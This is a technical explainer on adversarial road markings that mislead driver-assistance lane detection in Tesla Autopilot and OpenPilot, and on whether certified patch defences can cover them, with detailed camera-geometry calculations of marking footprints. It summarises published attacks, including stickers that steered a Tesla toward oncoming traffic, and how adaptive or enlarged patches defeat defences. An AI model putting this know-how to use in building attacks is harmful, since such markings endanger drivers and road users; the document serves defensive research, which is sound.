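# How large adversarial road markings appear to a car's camera, and whether certified patch defences can cover them

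## What are adversarial road markings, and what does a certified patch defence promise?

Adversarial road markings are patches or stickers that an attacker lays on a road so that a car's driver-assistance system misjudges where the lane is. To a driver they look like a stained repair or a few scraps of tape. From the camera image, the software computes a lane that bends away from the real one, or a lane where none exists, and steers the car along it. Since 2019, security researchers have built such markings against two systems in everyday use, Tesla's Autopilot and OpenPilot, which is open-source software that runs on a dashcam and can steer many car models.

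Certified patch defences come from a separate line of research, mostly on programs that name the object in a photograph. Such a defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size in the image can change the program's output, or can do so without raising an alert. Whether the proof could cover a road marking depends on how much of the camera image the marking fills, which changes as the car approaches.

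### From the camera to the steering

Lane centring keeps a car in the middle of its lane while the driver stays attentive and ready to take over. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design. A front camera records a frame, and software crops it to a much smaller area around the centre. The cropped image goes to a lane-detection network, a neural network trained on example images to locate lane lines. In OpenPilot this input measures 512 by 256 pixels, and the network processes 20 of them a second. For each one it outputs a left line, a right line and a driving path, as points one metre apart along the road ahead. The software blends these into a desired path, and a controller computes the steering angle needed to follow it. The car then turns its wheels towards that angle, by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second in the vehicles the paper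 considers.

*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) sorts lane detection networks into four types by how they represent a lane. One type, which Tesla has used, classifies each pixel as part of a lane line or not. Another, used by OpenPilot, fits a curve to each line. The third selects the line's position in each image row, and the fourth starts from straight candidate lines and shifts them sideways.

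A marking can mislead any of these because the network has learned which pixel patterns go with lane lines, and some patterns that mean nothing to a person change its output substantially. The crop also keeps the road surface, where the marking lies. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues attribute the weakness they found in a Tesla to a detector so sensitive to faint lines that it also picked up small stickers. Making the detector miss a real line was harder. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* describes patches that did this, but a driver would have noticed them.

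Little else in the system would catch the mistake. A car could check the lane against laser scans or detailed maps, but Sato and colleagues found that mass-market lane-centring systems of the time generally used neither.

The limit on steering protects the car to a degree. An error in one frame can turn the wheels by no more than 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, which at 72 km/h moves the car sideways by about 0.3 millimetres. A marking therefore has to cause errors in many consecutive frames as the car drives towards it and over it. Likewise, a single frame without protection has almost no effect, but a long run of them may let the car leave its lane.

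Fooling the network does not always send the car off course. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused misdetection more than 70% of the time still had no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some patches cause a wrong prediction that leads to unsafe driving.

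### Two kinds of marking

A dirty road patch is a printed patch, several metres wide and usually tens of metres long, that imitates a stained road repair. Sato and colleagues, who introduced it, limited its pattern to shades of grey and redrew the real lane lines on top wherever the patch covered them, so that a driver would still see the lane correctly.

The second kind is small stickers that imitate a lane line. Tencent Keen Security Lab placed a few at an intersection, where the Tesla detected them as a continuation of its lane and headed into the oncoming lane. Sato and Chen consider drawn or stickered lines less effective than road patches but a more severe weakness, because anyone can lay them quickly.

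### What the attacker may change

Research on certified defences replaces the patch, the printer and the road with an abstract rule about pixels, the patch threat model. The attacker controls every pixel inside one bounded region, may put that region anywhere in the image, and can touch nothing outside it. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write this down as follows. Let x be the clean image and r a mask that equals 0 inside the region and 1 everywhere else. The attacker can then produce any image of the form

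r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and z is any image whatever. The attacker also knows the defence in full. The defender knows neither the content nor the position of the patch, and has to assume a maximum size.

Most of this work assumes that the region is a single square. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) still do so in *MRCert*, and give the square's size in pixels. An attacker who controls a square can leave parts of it unchanged, so a guarantee against a square also covers any other shape that fits inside it, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*.

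The threat model gives an attacker more freedom than a real road does, because it allows any pixel values within the assumed region. Real markings must still work when printed and in shadow, without looking suspicious to a driver. But if a marking extends even one pixel beyond the assumed region, the proof no longer applies. The model also treats each image separately. OpenPilot's network carries 512 numbers over from one frame to the next, so a patch in an earlier frame can influence the current output in a way that a single-image proof does not cover.

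### Recovery, detection and what the proof attaches to

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) defines two guarantees of different strength. Here f(x) is the output on the clean image x, and x′ is any image the attacker can make from x under the threat model.

Certified recovery means that f(x′) = f(x) for every such x′. The output stays the same whatever the patch contains and wherever it sits.

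Certified detection adds a check that can raise an alert. It guarantees that for every x′, either the check raises the alert or f(x′) = f(x), so a patch can change the output only if it also triggers the alert. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantee of this type. The method covers each part of the image in turn, so that some of the covers must hide the patch completely, and compares the resulting predictions.

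Yatsura and colleagues state both definitions pixel by pixel, for networks that assign a label to every pixel. The first of Sato and Chen's four types treats lane lines in a similar way. For a network like OpenPilot's, which outputs coordinates, the definitions would first need a limit on how far a line may move and still count as "the same".

Detection is a weaker guarantee than recovery, but it usually reduces accuracy on clean images less. Some of its alerts will be false, and Xiang and colleagues observe that an attacker can trigger alerts at will to keep the system from giving any answer, which is serious for a vehicle without a human driver. A lane-centring system can hand over to its driver, but Sato and colleagues take the average reaction time to a road hazard as 2.5 seconds. A car at 72 km/h travels 50 metres in that time, so an alert that comes only when the patch is close will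 often come too late.

The guarantee has two further limits. It concerns only whether the network's output stays the same, so a certified output can still be wrong if the network misplaces the lane on a clean road. It also applies to particular images rather than to the defence as a whole, so researchers run the certification on a test set and report the fraction of images that pass. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes an ideal in which every clean image passes and any output without a warning is safe to use, but its practical goal is for as high a proportion of images as possible to pass.

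On the road, a frame may already contain the patch when the defence receives it. Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier recovery methods based on masking, which cover parts of the image, cannot certify a frame in which the patch has fooled the undefended network, even when they restore the right output. They designed MRCert to certify such frames for image classifiers.

### Defences without a proof

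Most patch defences offer no such guarantee. Their designers test them against known attacks and report how many of those attacks fail. Chiang and colleagues showed that a defence can do well in such tests and still fail against an attack adapted to it. A method that smooths out abrupt changes in pixel values kept an image classifier at 78% accuracy under attack by patches of 42 by 42 pixels. Once the attacker took the smoothing into account, accuracy fell to 14%. With a second defence, accuracy fell from 56% to 13% when the attacker accounted for it.

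Making the patch larger can also defeat such a defence. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a defence for person detectors that worked well against patches of the usual size. The defence no longer helped when they made each side of the patch one and a half times as long and let the attacker adapt to the defence. A single set of printed clothes then defeated nine defended detectors, with success rates above 64% against each.

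There is less evidence on defences for lane detection. Sato and colleagues tried five simple filters on the input image, such as compression and blurring. The dirty road patch still succeeded in 99 to 100% of cases at filter settings that did not harm normal driving. These filters were mainly meant for faint noise spread over a whole image, so their failure is not very surprising and does not show how well a defence designed for patches would work.

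*CertMask* (2025) notes that a certified defence avoids the cycle of attackers and defenders adapting to each other, but needs more computation. The guarantee of a certified defence also holds only up to a stated patch size.

### Metres on the road, pixels in the proof

Road markings and certificates measure size in different units. An attacker plans a marking in metres, based on lengths such as the width of a lane or a roll of adhesive patch. Jing and colleagues describe their stickers in physical units, then map them into the camera image. A defence's guarantee is computed for patches up to a maximum size, called the certified size, which is given in pixels or as a percentage of the image.

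A marking's pixel footprint is the set of image pixels it occupies in one camera frame. The footprint changes as the car moves. At 72 km/h and 20 frames a second, the car advances one metre between frames, and with every metre the marking ahead fills more of the image, until its nearest part drops out at the bottom. A patch whose size in metres is constant can therefore be within a certified size in pixels at one distance and exceed it a few frames later. CertMask leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

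The percentage of the image that a patch covers depends on whether it is measured against the full frame, which is the whole image the camera records, or the model crop, which is the smaller part that goes to the lane-detection network. The reference camera here has a full frame of 1164 by 874 pixels and a model crop of 512 by 256, the input size of OpenPilot's network. The table compares it with the Tesla camera that Tencent Keen Security Lab examined. The last column uses the 42 by 42 pixel patch that Chiang and colleagues tested, which covered 2% of their image. The pixel counts and shares are calculated from the image dimensions.

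| Image | Total pixels | 1% of the image, in pixels | Side of a square of that area | Share filled by a 42 by 42 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame, 1164 by 874 | 1,017,336 | 10,173 | 101 | 0.17% |
| Model crop, 512 by 256 | 131,072 | 1,311 | 36 | 1.35% |
| Tesla camera image, 1280 by 960 | 1,228,800 | 12,288 | 111 | 0.14% |

There is little ambiguity for the Tesla, because its lane network took the whole camera image as input and its lane output covered the full width and about 87% of the height. For the reference camera, however, one percent of the full frame has nearly eight times as many pixels as one percent of the crop.

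How the software turns the camera frame into the network's input also matters. Shrinking the whole frame reduces the number of pixels in a marking but doesn't change the percentage of the image it fills. Cropping the frame at its original scale keeps any of the marking's pixels that fall inside the crop, and they fill a larger percentage of the smaller image. Masking defences cover up parts of the network's input, which in a system like OpenPilot is the crop. A marking that fills 1% of the full frame and lies wholly inside the crop therefore fills 7.8% of the image the defence has to protect.

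## How does a rectangle of road become a region of pixels?

The number of pixels a marking fills depends on its width and length, its distance from the car, and the height and focal length of the camera. If the road is flat and the camera points straight ahead, parallel to the road, similar triangles give the exact number. The same method works for a tilted camera or a sloping road, though the result is different.

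### From a point on the road to a pixel

The simplest model of a camera is a pinhole camera, a dark box with a tiny hole in the front wall and a light sensor on the back wall. Light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through the hole and lands on one spot of the sensor. A good lens gathers far more light than a pinhole but forms nearly the same image.

Suppose the hole is at height h above the road, and a point on the road lies a distance Z ahead of the camera and X to its right. Seen from above, the ray from that point to the hole is the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are Z and X. Beyond the hole, the ray continues to the sensor and forms a smaller triangle with the same angles. The smaller triangle's shorter sides are f, the distance from the hole to the sensor, and u, the sideways distance from the sensor's centre to where the ray lands.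 Triangles with equal angles have sides in equal proportion, so u/f = X/Z.

Seen from the side, the point lies h below the hole, and the same argument gives v/f = h/Z for the vertical distance v on the sensor. Hence

u = f · X / Z

v = f · h / Z

The camera turns the hole's upside-down image upright, so the point appears u to the right of the centre column and v below the horizon row. As Z grows, v shrinks towards zero, so a flat road converges on the horizon row however far it runs. For a level camera, that row passes through the point straight ahead of the hole, which is close to the centre of the image for most cameras, according to the lecture notes *Pinhole Camera Model*.

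If f is measured in pixel widths instead of millimetres, u and v come out in pixels. ai-hpc's *camerad*, an independent guide to OpenPilot's camera software, lists a recent road camera with an 8.0 mm lens and a focal length of 2,648 pixels, which implies pixels about 0.003 mm wide. With a focal length of 910 pixels, an object one metre wide spans one pixel at 910 metres, ten at 91 metres and 91 at 10 metres.

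The two formulas depend only on ratios of lengths, so a model road at one-twelfth scale, filmed from one-twelfth of the height, produces the same image as the real road. Sato and colleagues used a miniature road at this scale to photograph a printed patch from 45 positions. Camera distances of 41.6 to 75 cm represented 5 to 9 metres on a real road.

### The reference camera

The worked examples use the EON dashcam because the published attacks on OpenPilot used it. Comma.ai, which develops OpenPilot, also makes the EON. *A Commute in Data* (Schäfer, Santana and colleagues, 2018) describes 33 hours of driving in California, recorded with the EON at 20 frames a second in a Honda Civic and a Toyota RAV4. Sato and colleagues took the driving clips for their main experiment from the RAV4 recordings.

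The full frame size of 1164 by 874 pixels comes from the ai-hpc guide, which lists it for the older hardware. The guide lists a different sensor chip from the Sony one in the paper by Schäfer and colleagues, but the chip's make does not affect the geometry. The focal length of 910 pixels is the value comma.ai tells participants to use in *calib challenge*, a programming exercise built on dashcam video.

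The camera's height is less certain, because owners mount the device behind the windscreens of many different cars. The examples assume 1.22 metres, a plausible height for a passenger car.

OpenPilot's code gives the model crop the same 910-pixel focal length as the full frame, so the crop keeps the frame's original scale. It puts the horizon at row 47.6 of 256, leaving about 208 rows below it. With a level, well-aligned camera, the crop covers columns 326 to 838 and rows 389 to 645 of the full frame, or 13% of its area. Scaling an image scales all the camera's parameters by the same factor (*A Wearable Data Collection System for Studying Micro-Level E-Scooter Behavior*, 2022). Halving the frame's width and height would therefore cut the focal length to 455 pixels and leave a marking with a quarter of its pixels.

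The crop also limits how close a marking can be and still be visible. Solving the second formula for distance gives Z = f · h / v. The bottom of the crop is 208.4 rows below the horizon, so the nearest road it shows is 5.3 metres ahead. The full frame shows road as close as 2.5 metres, unless the bonnet blocks it. The crop covers a 3.0-metre width of road at its bottom edge and 5.6 metres at a distance of 10 metres. The full width of a 3.6-metre lane fits in the crop only at 6.4 metres or farther.

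### The inverse-cube law

A marking of width w at distance Z is f · w / Z pixels wide in the image, so doubling the distance halves its width in pixels.

Its length along the road shrinks faster. A stretch that runs from Z to Z + ΔZ starts f · h / Z pixels below the horizon and ends f · h / (Z + ΔZ) pixels below it. The difference is its height in the image:

f · h · ΔZ / (Z · (Z + ΔZ))

For a short stretch of road, the height in the image is close to f · h · ΔZ / Z², so doubling the distance divides it by four. One factor of two comes from distant things looking smaller, and the other from the camera seeing distant road at a flatter angle. For a camera 1.22 metres above the road, an upright board 11 cm tall placed 10 metres away hides the metre of road behind it. At 40 metres, a 3 cm board is enough.

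Multiplying width by height gives the area of a short marking in pixels:

w · h · f² · ΔZ / Z³

A marking's area in the image falls with the cube of its distance, so a marking twice as far away covers about an eighth as many pixels. The table gives exact calculated figures for a one-metre square of road directly ahead of the reference camera.

| Distance to the near edge | Width at near edge, pixels | Width at far edge, pixels | Height, pixels | Area, pixels | Share of the model crop | Share of the full frame |
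|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 91.0 | 82.7 | 10.1 | 877 | 0.67% | 0.086% |
| 20 m | 45.5 | 43.3 | 2.6 | 117 | 0.090% | 0.012% |
| 40 m | 22.8 | 22.2 | 0.7 | 15 | 0.012% | 0.0015% |

The area falls by a factor of 7.5 from 10 to 20 metres, and by 7.7 from 20 to 40 metres. Both factors are slightly below 8 because these distances are measured to the square's near edge. When that edge moves from 10 to 20 metres, the middle of the square moves from 10.5 to 20.5, which is slightly less than double.

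At 40 metres the square is 23 pixels wide and less than one pixel high. Its area is only 15 pixels, but it touches one or two rows and 23 or 24 columns, depending on where it falls on the pixel grid, and so affects between 23 and 48 pixels. Most of these mix light from the marking with light from the road around it. A patch certificate has to count all of them, because it assumes that nothing outside the patch region changes. This rounding can double or triple the count for distant footprints but hardly matters for large, near ones.

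### Rectangles of any length

The published road patches are tens of metres long, and over such a length Z changes too much for the cube law to apply to the whole marking at once. It does apply to each thin strip across the marking. A strip of length dZ at distance Z contributes w · h · f² · dZ / Z³ pixels, and adding up all the strips from the near edge Z1 to the far edge Z2 gives

A = ½ · w · h · f² · (1/Z1² − 1/Z2²)

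For the reference camera, ½ · h · f² is about 505,000, so A is about 505,000 times the width times the bracket, with the width and distances in metres.

The formula for A also follows from the shape of the footprint. All points on the near edge have the same Z, so they lie on one image row, and the same is true of the far edge. Dividing the formula for u by the one for v gives u/v = X/h, which does not depend on Z. Since X is constant along each side of the marking, each side appears as a straight line towards the point where the centre column meets the horizon row. Lane lines converge there for the same reason. The footprint is therefore a trapezoid with parallel edges of f · w / Z1 and f · w / Z2 pixels and a height of f · h · (1/Z1 − 1/Z2) pixels. Half the sum of the parallel edges, times the height, is again A.

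The area also doesn't depend on X. If the attacker slides the marking sideways across the lane, its trapezoid leans over but covers the same number of pixels, as long as it stays within the image.

Most of those pixels come from the nearest few metres. Take a strip one metre wide that starts 10 metres ahead and ends at 30. Its footprint has 4,490 pixels:

| Part of the strip | Area, pixels | Share of the footprint |
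|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 m | 2,806 | 62.5% |
| 15 to 20 m | 982 | 21.9% |
| 20 to 30 m | 702 | 15.6% |

Continuing the strip to the horizon would add only 561 pixels. For any camera, half of the pixels of an endless strip lie between its near edge and a point 1.41 times as far away. An attacker can therefore make a marking much longer at its far end without enlarging its footprint much, but an extra metre at the near end adds many pixels. The footprint always grows in proportion to the marking's width.

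A long marking also grows more slowly in the image as the car approaches. When the car moves from 20 metres to 10 metres from the near edge of the 20-metre strip, the strip's image area grows by a factor of 4.7, compared with 7.5 for the square. An endless strip would grow by a factor of 4, because only the 1/Z1² term in the bracket would remain.

The region stops growing when the near edge passes below the bottom of the image. From then on, the formula uses the distance to the nearest visible road instead, which for the crop is always 5.3 metres. A strip one metre wide in the middle of the lane can therefore fill at most about 17,800 pixels, or 13.6%, of the crop, even if it runs to the horizon.

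### Newer cameras and model inputs

OpenPilot now runs on several generations of hardware. *comma 1M*, a large driving dataset from comma.ai, combines video from four of them and warns that resolution and field of view differ between generations. According to ai-hpc, the current road camera has one of two sensors. One produces images of 1928 by 1208 pixels with a focal length of 2,648 pixels, and the other produces images of 1344 by 760 pixels with a focal length of about 1,142 pixels. A second, wide-angle road camera has a focal length of 567 pixels.

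A marking's area in pixels grows with the square of the focal length, so the same marking covers very different numbers of pixels in these images. The code compensates by resampling each camera's image to a standard view before the network receives it. For the main input, that view is still 512 by 256 pixels with a focal length of 910. The code also defines a wider view of the same size with a focal length of 455. This view shows twice as much road from left to right, but the road at its bottom edge is also 5.3 metres away.

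The next table also gives calculated values for the one-metre square, with its near edge at 10 metres and every camera at a height of 1.22 metres.

| Image | Size, pixels | Focal length, pixels | Area of the square, pixels | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference camera, full frame | 1164 by 874 | 910 | 877 | 0.086% |
| Current road camera, larger frame | 1928 by 1208 | 2,648 | 7,423 | 0.32% |
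| Current road camera, smaller frame | 1344 by 760 | 1,142 | 1,381 | 0.14% |
| Current wide camera | 1928 by 1208 | 567 | 340 | 0.015% |
| Main model input (the model crop) | 512 by 256 | 910 | 877 | 0.67% |
| Wide model input | 512 by 256 | 455 | 219 | 0.17% |

The share of the image that a marking covers differs by a factor of more than 40 between the wide camera's frame and the network's main input, even for the same marking at the same distance. For the main input, however, results for the reference camera also apply to the newer hardware.

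The way the software packs the input has changed more. The OpenPilot version that Sato and colleagues attacked took one frame at a time. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an outside description of the software, reports that later networks received two consecutive frames, stacked into an array of 12 layers of 256 by 128 values. Brightness keeps its full resolution, because four of the six layers for each frame together hold the values for all 512 by 256 pixels. The other two layers hold colour at half that resolution in each direction. Since version 0.10, one network has processed the images and a separate one has planned the driving.

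Stacking frames matters for a patch certificate because a marking then appears twice in one input. At 72 km/h the car moves a metre between frames, so a square that starts 10 metres away in the newer frame started 11 metres away in the older one. It fills 877 pixels in the newer frame and 667 in the older, at slightly different positions. A proof that covers one patch in one image would have to be extended to cover both regions.

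### The bird's-eye view

The two projection formulas can also run backwards. Let a be the centre column and b the horizon row of the image. Then a road point at X and Z appears at

column = (f · X + a · Z) / Z

row = (b · Z + f · h) / Z

and a pixel below the horizon shows the road at

Z = f · h / (row − b)

X = h · (column − a) / (row − b)

In the model crop, a is 256 and b is 47.6. The pixel at column 301.5 and row 158.6 therefore shows a point 10 metres ahead and half a metre to the right, which is the near right corner of the one-metre square.

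A map of this kind, in which both new coordinates are ratios of linear expressions with the same denominator, is called a homography. It keeps straight lines straight but does not preserve lengths or areas. A general homography has eight free parameters, and each point whose position is known both on the road and in the image fixes two. We can therefore find the whole map from the four corners of one rectangle of known size, such as a painted road marking, without knowing the camera's focal length or height.

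Applying the backward formulas to a whole image produces the bird's-eye view, in which a metre of road has the same number of pixels everywhere and the trapezoid becomes a rectangle again. Sato and colleagues placed their patches in this view. They calculated the pixels per metre, put the patch at a fixed spot on the road in each frame, and projected the result back into the camera's view. They could also shift and turn the bird's-eye view to imitate a car that had drifted off course. In their example of a one-metre shift and a ten-degree turn, the frame lost parts of its edges, but the much smaller crop remained complete.

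The bird's-eye view gives the road a uniform scale but adds no detail. One pixel of the reference camera covers a piece of road Z/f wide and about Z²/(f · h) long. At 10 metres that is 1.1 by 9 cm, at 20 metres 2.2 by 36 cm, and at 40 metres 4.4 cm by 1.4 metres. A bird's-eye image with one pixel per 5 cm therefore stretches a single camera row at 40 metres over nearly 30 rows. The formulas also assume that every pixel shows a point on the ground, so anything that stands above the road, such as a car or a tree, is smeared away from the camera.

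OpenPilot uses another homography to prepare the model crop. As comma.ai explains in *calib challenge*, the device never sits perfectly straight, and its pitch and yaw relative to the car vary between installations. The software estimates these angles while the car drives and computes the image that a correctly aligned camera would have recorded from the same spot. This correction works for tall objects as well as for the road, because turning a camera about its own centre does not change which objects block others from view. If the estimate is right, the horizon stays near row 48 of the crop even though it moves in the full frame.

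### Lens distortion and other departures from the pinhole

Real lenses bend straight lines slightly. A common description is the Brown-Conrady model, for which the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) publishes five coefficients for each of its eight cameras. Let s be a pixel's distance from the image centre divided by the focal length. The main part of the model multiplies that distance by

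1 + k1 · s² + k2 · s⁴ + k3 · s⁶

A negative k1 pulls points towards the centre, so straight edges bulge, and a positive k1 pushes them outwards. Two further coefficients describe the sideways shifts when the lens and sensor are not quite parallel. Engineers find all five coefficients by photographing a checkerboard, whose lines they know to be straight. The e-scooter project used 15 to 20 such pictures.

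The correction grows with the square of s, so it matters most in the corners of the frame. If the reference camera had k1 = −0.1 (an illustrative value) and no other distortion, the corners of the full frame would move inwards by 47 pixels and the bottom corners of the crop by 4. The near corners of the one-metre square at 10 metres would move by 0.2 pixels, and its area would shrink by about 0.6%. By comparison, a ten-centimetre error in the assumed camera height would change the area by 8%. The pinhole formulas are therefore accurate enough for markings in the car's own lane, at least with the main camera. They are less accurate for the wide camera, which ai-hpc describes as a fisheye. OpenPilot's alignment step cannot remove the curvature, because a homography keeps straight lines straight.

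Processing inside the camera also spreads a marking's influence slightly beyond its outline. Each pixel on the sensor measures only one colour, and the software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. Resampling the image to the standard view blends neighbouring pixels again. Both steps add a thin border to the footprint. This border is negligible at 10 metres but not at 40, where the whole square is less than a pixel high.

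Automatic exposure could in principle spread a marking's influence much further. On the current hardware, according to ai-hpc, the software sets the exposure from the median brightness of a rectangle that covers most of the frame. A marking that shifts this median changes pixels all over the image, which the patch threat model does not allow. Small and distant markings should be harmless in this respect, because a marking that fills a few percent of the rectangle barely shifts the median. A wide patch just in front of the car fills much more of the rectangle, so it could shift the median more.

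## How much do pitch, camera height and road slope change the footprint?

The formulas so far assume a level camera above a flat road. In practice, the camera pitches when the car brakes or crosses a bump, the road ahead rises and falls, and camera height varies between vehicles. Pitch mostly moves a footprint up or down the image and hardly changes its area, but camera height and changes of slope do change it, sometimes by half or more.

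### A camera that points down

Suppose the camera points down by an angle θ. A point on the road still lies a distance Z ahead of the camera and h below it. Its size in the image, however, depends on its depth d, which is its distance along the direction in which the camera points. The distance ahead contributes Z · cos θ to the depth, and the drop to the road contributes h · sin θ:

d = Z · cos θ + h · sin θ

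The point lies h · cos θ − Z · sin θ below the camera's line of sight, so similar triangles now give

u = f · X / d

v = f · (h · cos θ − Z · sin θ) / d

where v counts rows down from the centre of the full frame. For a camera that points up, θ is negative.

A thin strip across a marking, of length dZ along the road, is f · w / d pixels wide and f · h · dZ / d² pixels high. Each metre of road adds cos θ metres of depth. Adding up the strips from the near edge, at depth d1, to the far edge, at depth d2, gives

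A = ½ · w · h · f² · (1/d1² − 1/d2²) / cos θ

With θ = 0 this is the formula for a level camera.

The longest patches that Sato and colleagues used were 36 metres long and started 7 metres ahead of the car in the first frame, so they ended at 43 metres. Pitching the reference camera down by 5° raises d1 from 7.00 to 7.08 metres, lowers d2 from 43.00 to 42.94 metres, and reduces the area of the footprint by 1.9%. Pitching the camera up by 5° increases the area by 4.4%. Both percentages apply to a marking of any width, provided all of it stays in the image.

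Pitch changes the patch's area so little because a camera that turns about its own centre receives the same rays from the road, but at different places on the sensor. A flat sensor slightly stretches whatever lies far from its centre. Pitching the camera down moves the near end of the patch, which contains most of its pixels, closer to the centre, so the area shrinks slightly.

The position of the footprint changes much more. A pitch of θ moves the horizon row by f · tan θ, which is 15.9 pixels for one degree with the reference camera, and moves the road by nearly the same amount. A downward pitch moves the road up in the image. A one-metre square of road that starts 20 metres ahead is only 2.6 pixels high, so one degree of pitch moves it by about six times its height.

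This movement alone does not affect a certificate that allows the patch to be anywhere in the image. It does matter at the edges of the model crop and for a defence that assumes where the road lies.

### What a fixed crop shows

If the software crops every frame at the same place, uncorrected pitch changes which part of the road the crop shows. The table gives calculated values for the reference camera. The last column is for a strip that runs along the middle of the lane from under the car to the horizon.

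| Pitch | Area of a marking from 7 to 43 m | Horizon row in the crop | Nearest visible road | Share of the crop that a one-metre-wide strip fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3° up | +2.3% | 95 | 7.0 m | 8.1% |
| 1° up | +0.7% | 63 | 5.8 m | 11.6% |
| Level | 0 | 48 | 5.3 m | 13.6% |
| 1° down | −0.6% | 32 | 4.9 m | 15.7% |
| 3° down | −1.4% | 0 | 4.3 m | 20.5% |

When the camera is pitched 3° down, the horizon reaches the top edge of the crop. A steeper pitch also cuts off the far road. At 5° down, the crop loses everything beyond 35 metres, although that stretch of road takes up few pixels.

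The bottom edge matters more for a patch defence, because the nearest stretch of road takes up the most pixels. A marking that runs under the car fills two and a half times as much of the crop when the camera is pitched 3° down as when it is pitched 3° up. Pitch can therefore be ignored for a marking in full view, but not for one that the car has begun to drive over.

### Errors in judging distance

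In the flat-road formula Z = f · h / v, v is measured from the horizon row, so software that misplaces the horizon also gets distances wrong. A point 30 metres ahead lies only 2.3° below the horizon. An uncorrected upward pitch of one degree makes it appear 21 metres away, and the same pitch downward makes it appear 53 metres away. For a point 10 metres ahead, the same errors give 8.7 and 11.7 metres. One degree of downward pitch also makes road more than 70 metres away appear above the assumed horizon, where the formula no longer gives a distance.

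The error is worse when predicting how many pixels a marking fills, because that area shrinks with the cube of the distance. A one-metre square at 30 metres fills 36 pixels, but mistaking its distance for 21 metres would give an estimate of 102 pixels, and mistaking it for 53 metres would give 7.

Sato and colleagues marked the patch's position by hand in the bird's-eye view of every camera frame, following the lane's width and shape. This probably compensated for some of the pitch in their recordings, because the lane lines move with the road.

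Trained networks can make a similar mistake. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates distances from one photograph. The experiment cropped each image at seven heights to imitate pitch changes of two to three degrees. MonoDepth's output reflected only about 71% of the change by one measure, which shifted its estimated distances to obstacles. That figure does not carry over to OpenPilot, because MonoDepth is an old network that does not detect lanes, but a network can learn to rely on a camera angle that stayed nearly constant in its training images.

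Methods that judge distance by apparent size should be much less affected. However, *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) states that 2° of pitch can cause distance errors above 10% in a method based on the height of printed characters. This is hard to reconcile with the pinhole model, in which 2° of pitch changes the height of an upright character near the middle of the image by well under 1%.

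### Camera height

For a level camera, the footprint's area is exactly proportional to the camera height h. Raising the camera increases each road point's distance below the horizon in proportion to h but doesn't change its column, so the footprint gets taller without getting wider.

A truck's camera might sit 2.44 metres above the road, twice the height of the reference camera. The one-metre square at 20 metres then fills 235 pixels instead of 117. Some fleet cameras are lower. Ontrak Solutions' *How to calibrate from the dascham* requires a height of at least 1.6 metres, at which every footprint in full view fills 31% more pixels than in the reference camera's image.

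The higher camera also sees less of the road just in front of the vehicle. With the same crop, the nearest visible road is 10.7 metres ahead of the truck's camera, compared with 5.3 metres for the car's. A strip one metre wide that runs under the vehicle fills 6.8% of the truck's crop, half the share it fills in the car's. So distant markings have larger footprints in the truck's camera, but the largest footprint a long marking can reach is smaller.

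Passengers and luggage have a small effect. For *Motor Vehicle Pitch Associated With Hard Brake Application*, Anderson and Anderson (2008) loaded seven vehicles with different numbers of people and weights and found average changes in bumper height of 1.3 to 3.0 centimetres. If the camera sinks by the same amount, footprints shrink by 1 to 2.5%.

### When the road ahead changes slope

Road slope affects the footprint only if it changes between the car and the marking. On a constant slope, the camera has the same height and angle relative to the road as it does on flat ground.

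Suppose the road is flat for a distance S and then rises at an angle φ. At a distance Z beyond the foot of the rise, the road has climbed (Z − S) · tan φ, so it lies that much less far below the camera. For a level camera, the row is then

v = f · (h + S · tan φ) / Z − f · tan φ

The last term is the same for every point on the rise, so it moves the whole footprint up without changing its size. The rest is the flat-road formula with h + S · tan φ in place of h, so a marking on the rise has the same size footprint as it would on a flat road with a higher camera. At a crest, where the road tips downward, φ is negative and the camera is in effect lower.

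A 2° rise that starts 20 metres ahead adds 0.70 metres to the camera's effective height of 1.22 metres, so the footprints of markings beyond that point grow by 57%. A 2° crest at the same distance subtracts 0.70 metres, and the footprints shrink by 57%. The next table shows the calculated size in pixels of a one-metre square that starts where the slope changes.

| Distance to the change of slope | Flat road | 2° rise | 2° crest | Change in area |
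|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 877 | 1,128 | 626 | ±29% |
| 20 m | 117 | 185 | 50 | ±57% |
| 30 m | 36 | 66 | 5 | ±86% |

If the 2° crest is more than 35 metres ahead, it hides all the road behind it, so a marking just beyond a crest appears in fewer frames as the car approaches. A marking on a rise becomes conspicuous earlier. The percentage changes are largest where the footprint has the fewest pixels, and they shrink as the car nears the change of slope.

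Real roads change slope gradually. *TerrainForge* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates drives over altered roads and joins one slope to the next with a parabolic curve. Beyond the end of the curve, the road lies where it would if the slope had changed abruptly at the curve's midpoint, so the calculation above still holds if S is the distance to that midpoint. On the curve, the effect builds gradually.

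Comma.ai's support page, *comma support*, lists hills among the conditions that can stop OpenPilot's lane centring from working as intended. The page gives no reason, and steering on a hill depends on more than how large things appear in the image.

### How much cars pitch in practice

Braking tilts a car forward on its springs. Anderson and Anderson measured this in hard stops at average decelerations of 0.69 to 0.86 g. Most front bumpers dropped by 5.6 to 9.9 centimetres, and most rear bumpers rose by 9.9 to 10.9 centimetres. If the bumpers are 4.8 metres apart and reached these extremes at the same moment, the cars pitched down by 1.8 to 2.5°. A large SUV's bumpers moved more, which implies a pitch of almost 3°.

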